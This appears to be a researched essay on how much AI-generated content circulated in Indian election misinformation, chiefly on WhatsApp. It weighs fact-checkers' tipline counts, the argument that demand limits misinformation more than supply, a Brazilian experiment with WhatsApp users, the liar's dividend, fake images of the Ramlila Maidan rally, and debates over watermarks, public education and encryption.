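The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, part of an alliance of Indian fact-checkers, opened a WhatsApp tipline in March 2024. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina (2024), describes the work in *Year of elections*. Anyone could send a recording or video they suspected was AI-made. The unit ran several detection tools on it, and if at least three indicated AI, forensic specialists examined it too. The tipline received hundreds of different files, mostly videos.

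Raina reports fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio tracks. Many of these videos paired an AI voice with pictures made without generative AI. The *Nature* count did not include audio, and an examiner looking for odd textures would have found nothing wrong with such a video.

Raina calls these videos cheapfakes too, although the word usually means media made without AI. So when fact-checkers say that cheapfakes outnumbered deepfakes, some of the cheapfakes may contain cloned voices. This is probably the most serious gap in the WhatsApp counts. Its size is hard to estimate because Raina gives no totals and detection tools often struggle with AI speech, especially under music or background noise.

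### Why fact-checkers' shares are not prevalence

A false message gets into a fact-checker's files only if it reaches the fact-checker, seems worth the time and can be checked. A fake of a film star on a public platform has a good chance of meeting these conditions, but a rumour in a village group has very little chance. Each published check also counts once, whether a thousand or ten million people saw the item.

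If one in every 100 misleading items were made with AI, and fact-checkers were ten times as likely to take up an AI item as any other, AI would account for about 9% of their reports. The tipline is an extreme case of this selection because it asked for suspected AI content.

In 2024 this selection probably favoured AI content, since platforms and the press were so interested in deepfakes. Sinha complained that social media companies had put their money into debunking them and "should have researched the market better". Even on the tipline, most of the flagged content had been manipulated with simple methods. The fact-checkers' account is more convincing because they had every reason to notice deepfakes and still found mostly cheapfakes. Little AI content appeared in the WhatsApp counts either, and their biases are quite different. But the tipline didn't accept still images, and Garimella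 and Chauchard's 2026 study covered only still images, so those two sources can't directly confirm each other.

### Does it matter who makes the fakes?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits misinformation much more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet most internet users consume very few of them. Most are consumed by a small, very active minority who seek them out because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. More false content would have to compete for the same limited attention. Better-made fakes would also have little effect, because reliable news is so much more common. For misinformation to outweigh reliable content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.

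Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, from a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also describe an Indian cheapfake in which someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict a victory for Modi. Like a fact-checker's files, the database may be missing many cases, as they acknowledge.

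The Indian counts fit this argument without testing it, since the tools were also new.

There are good reasons to doubt that the argument transfers to India. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies. In a sequel, *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay point out that most people get their news from a few trusted sources, which would lose their audience if they published fakes. On WhatsApp the trusted source is often a relative, so a newspaper's concern for its reputation offers little protection. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an interview about a study that Chauchard co-wrote, describes misinformation flowing through "local WhatsApp communities where trust is personal".

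Kapoor and Narayanan also write that their analysis may apply best where the leading parties can reach voters about equally well. India does not fit that description well, because the BJP has a much larger network than its rivals.

Other critics accept that AI content is rare but argue that it still matters. Pothuru, in *Deepfakes, cloned voices, and digital media literacy*, recalls a 2020 deepfake of the BJP politician Manoj Tiwari speaking Hindi and Haryanvi, which spread across thousands of WhatsApp groups. That single video was apparently harmless, but a malicious one could have spread the same way. Pothuru also describes AI-made pornographic images of Muslim women with Hindu men. These images are meant to humiliate the women, and their rarity among all messages does not lessen that harm. In the United States, the researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that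 deepfakes had seemed to stir up partisan animosity "quite effectively".

The objection that the technology was young is harder to settle. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people predicted floods of AI misinformation after new language models were released in 2019 and 2023, and were wrong both times. But those models were much weaker than today's. And a few hundred dollars per fake, though cheap for one, is expensive for someone making a hundred a day. AI could therefore make a real difference to volume if the extra fakes found an audience, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether they would.

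Daepp and colleagues, who put more weight on the law and reputation, name both groups of writers among those whose explanations they dispute.

### Seeing a rumour and believing it

Even a perfect count of AI content would not show whether it changed anyone's mind. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, measured exposure and belief separately in an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil. For three weeks before the 2022 presidential election, a randomly chosen group turned off the automatic download of images, videos and audio. The researchers asked this group not to open the files manually and checked whether they complied. All participants took a survey a few days after the vote.

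People in this group remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also remembered fewer true headlines, though that drop was smaller. But on average they were no better at judging whether the rumours were true, and no less polarised.

The average hid two opposite effects. People who had received political content several times a day got better at recognising false rumours, while those who had rarely received any got worse.

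The experiment removed almost all multimedia, whether or not it was made with AI. If this barely changed average beliefs, removing only the AI images would presumably change them even less. This inference is reasonable for ordinary AI content over a few weeks, but it doesn't cover years of exposure or a single sensational fake shared the night before a vote.

### A real recording called fake

AI can also do harm when evidence is genuine, because people can dismiss it as an AI fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) describes an Indian case from July 2023. K. Annamalai, a BJP politician, released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, appeared to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Thiagarajan said the clips were AI fabrications. Three independent experts who examined them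 for the news site *Rest of World* concluded that the first might have been tampered with but the second was authentic.

A denial like this can work even if deepfakes are rare, since the politician needs only to persuade people that a fake is possible. Chauchard and Garimella argue in their 2026 paper that the hype about deepfakes made such denials easier. This is plausible but difficult to show. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, told the Reuters Institute that people were already using AI as an excuse to dismiss real footage, though there was not yet enough evidence of the wider effect on public confidence. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that politicians disowned genuine recordings before generative AI, as Donald Trump did with the *Access Hollywood* tape. They think partisanship and existing trust in the politician matter more than the technology.

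### Citing the comment for something else

Some later writers cite the *Nature* comment for its observations about the AI images rather than its count. Pothuru cites it for the point that AI images resembling animation can still move and persuade people, but omits the researchers' caution that this needs more study. Pothuru separately accepts that several studies found the fears about the 2024 elections overblown.

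A blog post, *AI and Misinformation*, lists the comment as a reference and concludes that AI is "already warping our view of reality". The count doesn't support that conclusion because it didn't measure what anyone believed.

### Uttar Pradesh before the 2027 election

Uttar Pradesh, where the researchers collected their messages, is due to elect a new assembly in 2027, and its politicians' supporters are already using AI openly. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation*, published in December 2026, opens with a ten-second AI video showing the opposition leader Akhilesh Yadav as a pole dancer. A Facebook page with 2.6 million followers, UP Ka Report Card, paid to run it as an advertisement. The page supports Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister, and belongs to a network linked to a firm called Appinventiv. Since late August it had spent over 300,000 rupees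 on nearly 150 political advertisements.

Nobody is likely to mistake the dancing video for real footage. A count of forwarded messages would not include it unless people copied it to WhatsApp. The page could pay to show it to people instead of waiting for them to pass it on.

Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls*, quotes unnamed officials who expect hostile groups to increase their output from five or ten fake videos of politicians a day to at least 100 or 150. They believe these groups want to overwhelm fact-checkers and will target rural areas through WhatsApp. The officials offer no public evidence for the numbers.

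Nanjappa also reports, without naming a source, that 75% of voters were exposed to synthetic media during the 2024 election. This sounds incompatible with a figure near 1%, but it isn't. If 1% of images are AI-made and a person sees *n* images chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one AI image is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of images are AI-generated, a person who sees 100 images at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one AI-generated image, and a person who sees 138 has a 75% chance. A voter would reach 138 by looking at about three images a day during the six weeks of voting. The share of people who have ever seen AI content will almost always be far larger than AI's share of the content.

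There seems to be no later count of AI content on Indian WhatsApp to compare with these warnings, and the 2023 method would no longer work well. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed the image generators available by October 2026. Users can now fix one part of a picture, such as a malformed hand, by asking the software to redraw it. Developers also advertise readable text in many languages and faces that stay the same from one picture to the next. Examiners looking for visible flaws would miss more than they did in 2023, so a finding of 1% would be much less reassuring.

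The nearest recent figures come from the United States. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, from November 2026, covers what candidates posted on their websites and X accounts and sent by email between 2023 and 2025. Detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 texts and 6.1% of about 105,000 images as AI-generated. These are shares of what campaigns put out, whether or not it was misleading, while the WhatsApp studies measured what ordinary people received.

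The image figure is also unreliable. At the false-alarm rate from its test, the detector would have flagged more than 6.1% of the images even if no campaign had used AI. It presumably made fewer mistakes on campaign photographs, but nobody knows how many fewer.

### The crowd at Ramlila Maidan

On 1 November 2026 the opposition INDIA alliance, which includes the Congress party, held a rally at Ramlila Maidan in Delhi. The next day the BJP minister Kiren Rijiju accused Congress of circulating an AI-generated photograph to exaggerate the crowd (Mithun MK, *Rijiju says Congress used AI image to inflate Ramlila crowd*, 2026). Jagdish Thakor, a member of Congress's top committee, had posted the disputed image on X, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (2026). Mathrubhumi's *‘എഐ ചിത്രംപോലും ഉണ്ടാക്കാനറിയില്ല’* (2026), in Malayalam,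 also names the Congress MP Vamsi Gaddam in connection with the accusation, and its headline mentions a video that Congress shared.

Fake images of the rally did circulate. Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Images Falsely Linked to INDIA's ‘Chalo Dilli’ Rally*, checked two for the news site *The Quint*. One supposedly showed the crowd at 9:30 in the morning, but the stage didn't match a Reuters photograph and the faces on the banners didn't resemble the Congress leaders. The other was an invented newspaper report about packed trains, which gave the wrong weekday for its date, calling Tuesday, 27 October 2026 a Monday. Three days later Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Shared To Show INDIA Bloc’s Rally at Ramlila Maidan*, debunked another crowd picture. All three images carried an invisible watermark showing that OpenAI's tools had made or edited them.

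However, neither fact-check names the people who posted the images or identifies any of the images as the one Rijiju attacked. Rijiju may well have been right about Thakor's picture, but the fact-checks don't establish that, or that the party had the picture made. A fake picture of a crowd also doesn't show that the real crowd was small. *The Quint* also debunked an old, unrelated photograph that people had passed off as the rally, so cheapfakes were still in use.

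### The advice in *Nature*

Garimella and Chauchard recommended watermarks for AI content, public education and research on detection, and they opposed weakening encryption.

In the rally case, a watermark was more informative than a detector. One commercial detector rated the morning crowd picture only 69% likely to be AI-made, whereas the picture's watermark tied it to a particular company's tools. But most Indian misinformation in these studies was not made with AI, and a watermark on AI images would not have exposed the Amit Shah video. People who want to deceive can also run software on their own computers, where a hosted service has no control over it. Wu and colleagues also stress that a watermark can show where a file came from but not whether the event in it happened.

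Public education that only warns about deepfakes could make people more sceptical of true news and make it easier for politicians to deny real recordings. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies in 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Pothuru still considers education essential for rural people who are new to the internet, and wants programmes suited to their culture and level of literacy. Lack of knowledge may not be the main obstacle, though. In *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (Vaid, 2025), a young woman in Delhi says that her family had fact-checked her uncle's anti-Muslim forwards and that it "seemed to make no difference".

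Researchers have to keep updating detection methods as new generators appear. Gregory told the Reuters Institute that detectors often work only for a particular kind of manipulation, and that advice on spotting glitches quickly goes out of date. Better detectors would still help fact-checkers, particularly with audio, but WhatsApp can't run them on its servers because it can't read the messages.

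Because of that limitation, encryption lets known falsehoods keep circulating, which is the strongest objection to protecting it. In 2018, rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led mobs to kill more than a dozen people. Garimella accepts that encryption makes moderation difficult, but he told Vaid that governments should not use misinformation as a reason to break it. Platforms can slow rumours without reading messages. WhatsApp says its forwarding limits reduced the spread of highly forwarded messages by over 70%.

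The Indian government's record also supports his caution. In April 2023 it changed its internet rules to require platforms to act against posts about government business that an official fact-checking unit had called false. The 1% figure adds little to this argument, because most misinformation on WhatsApp was made without AI, and a government could use that misinformation to justify reading private messages.
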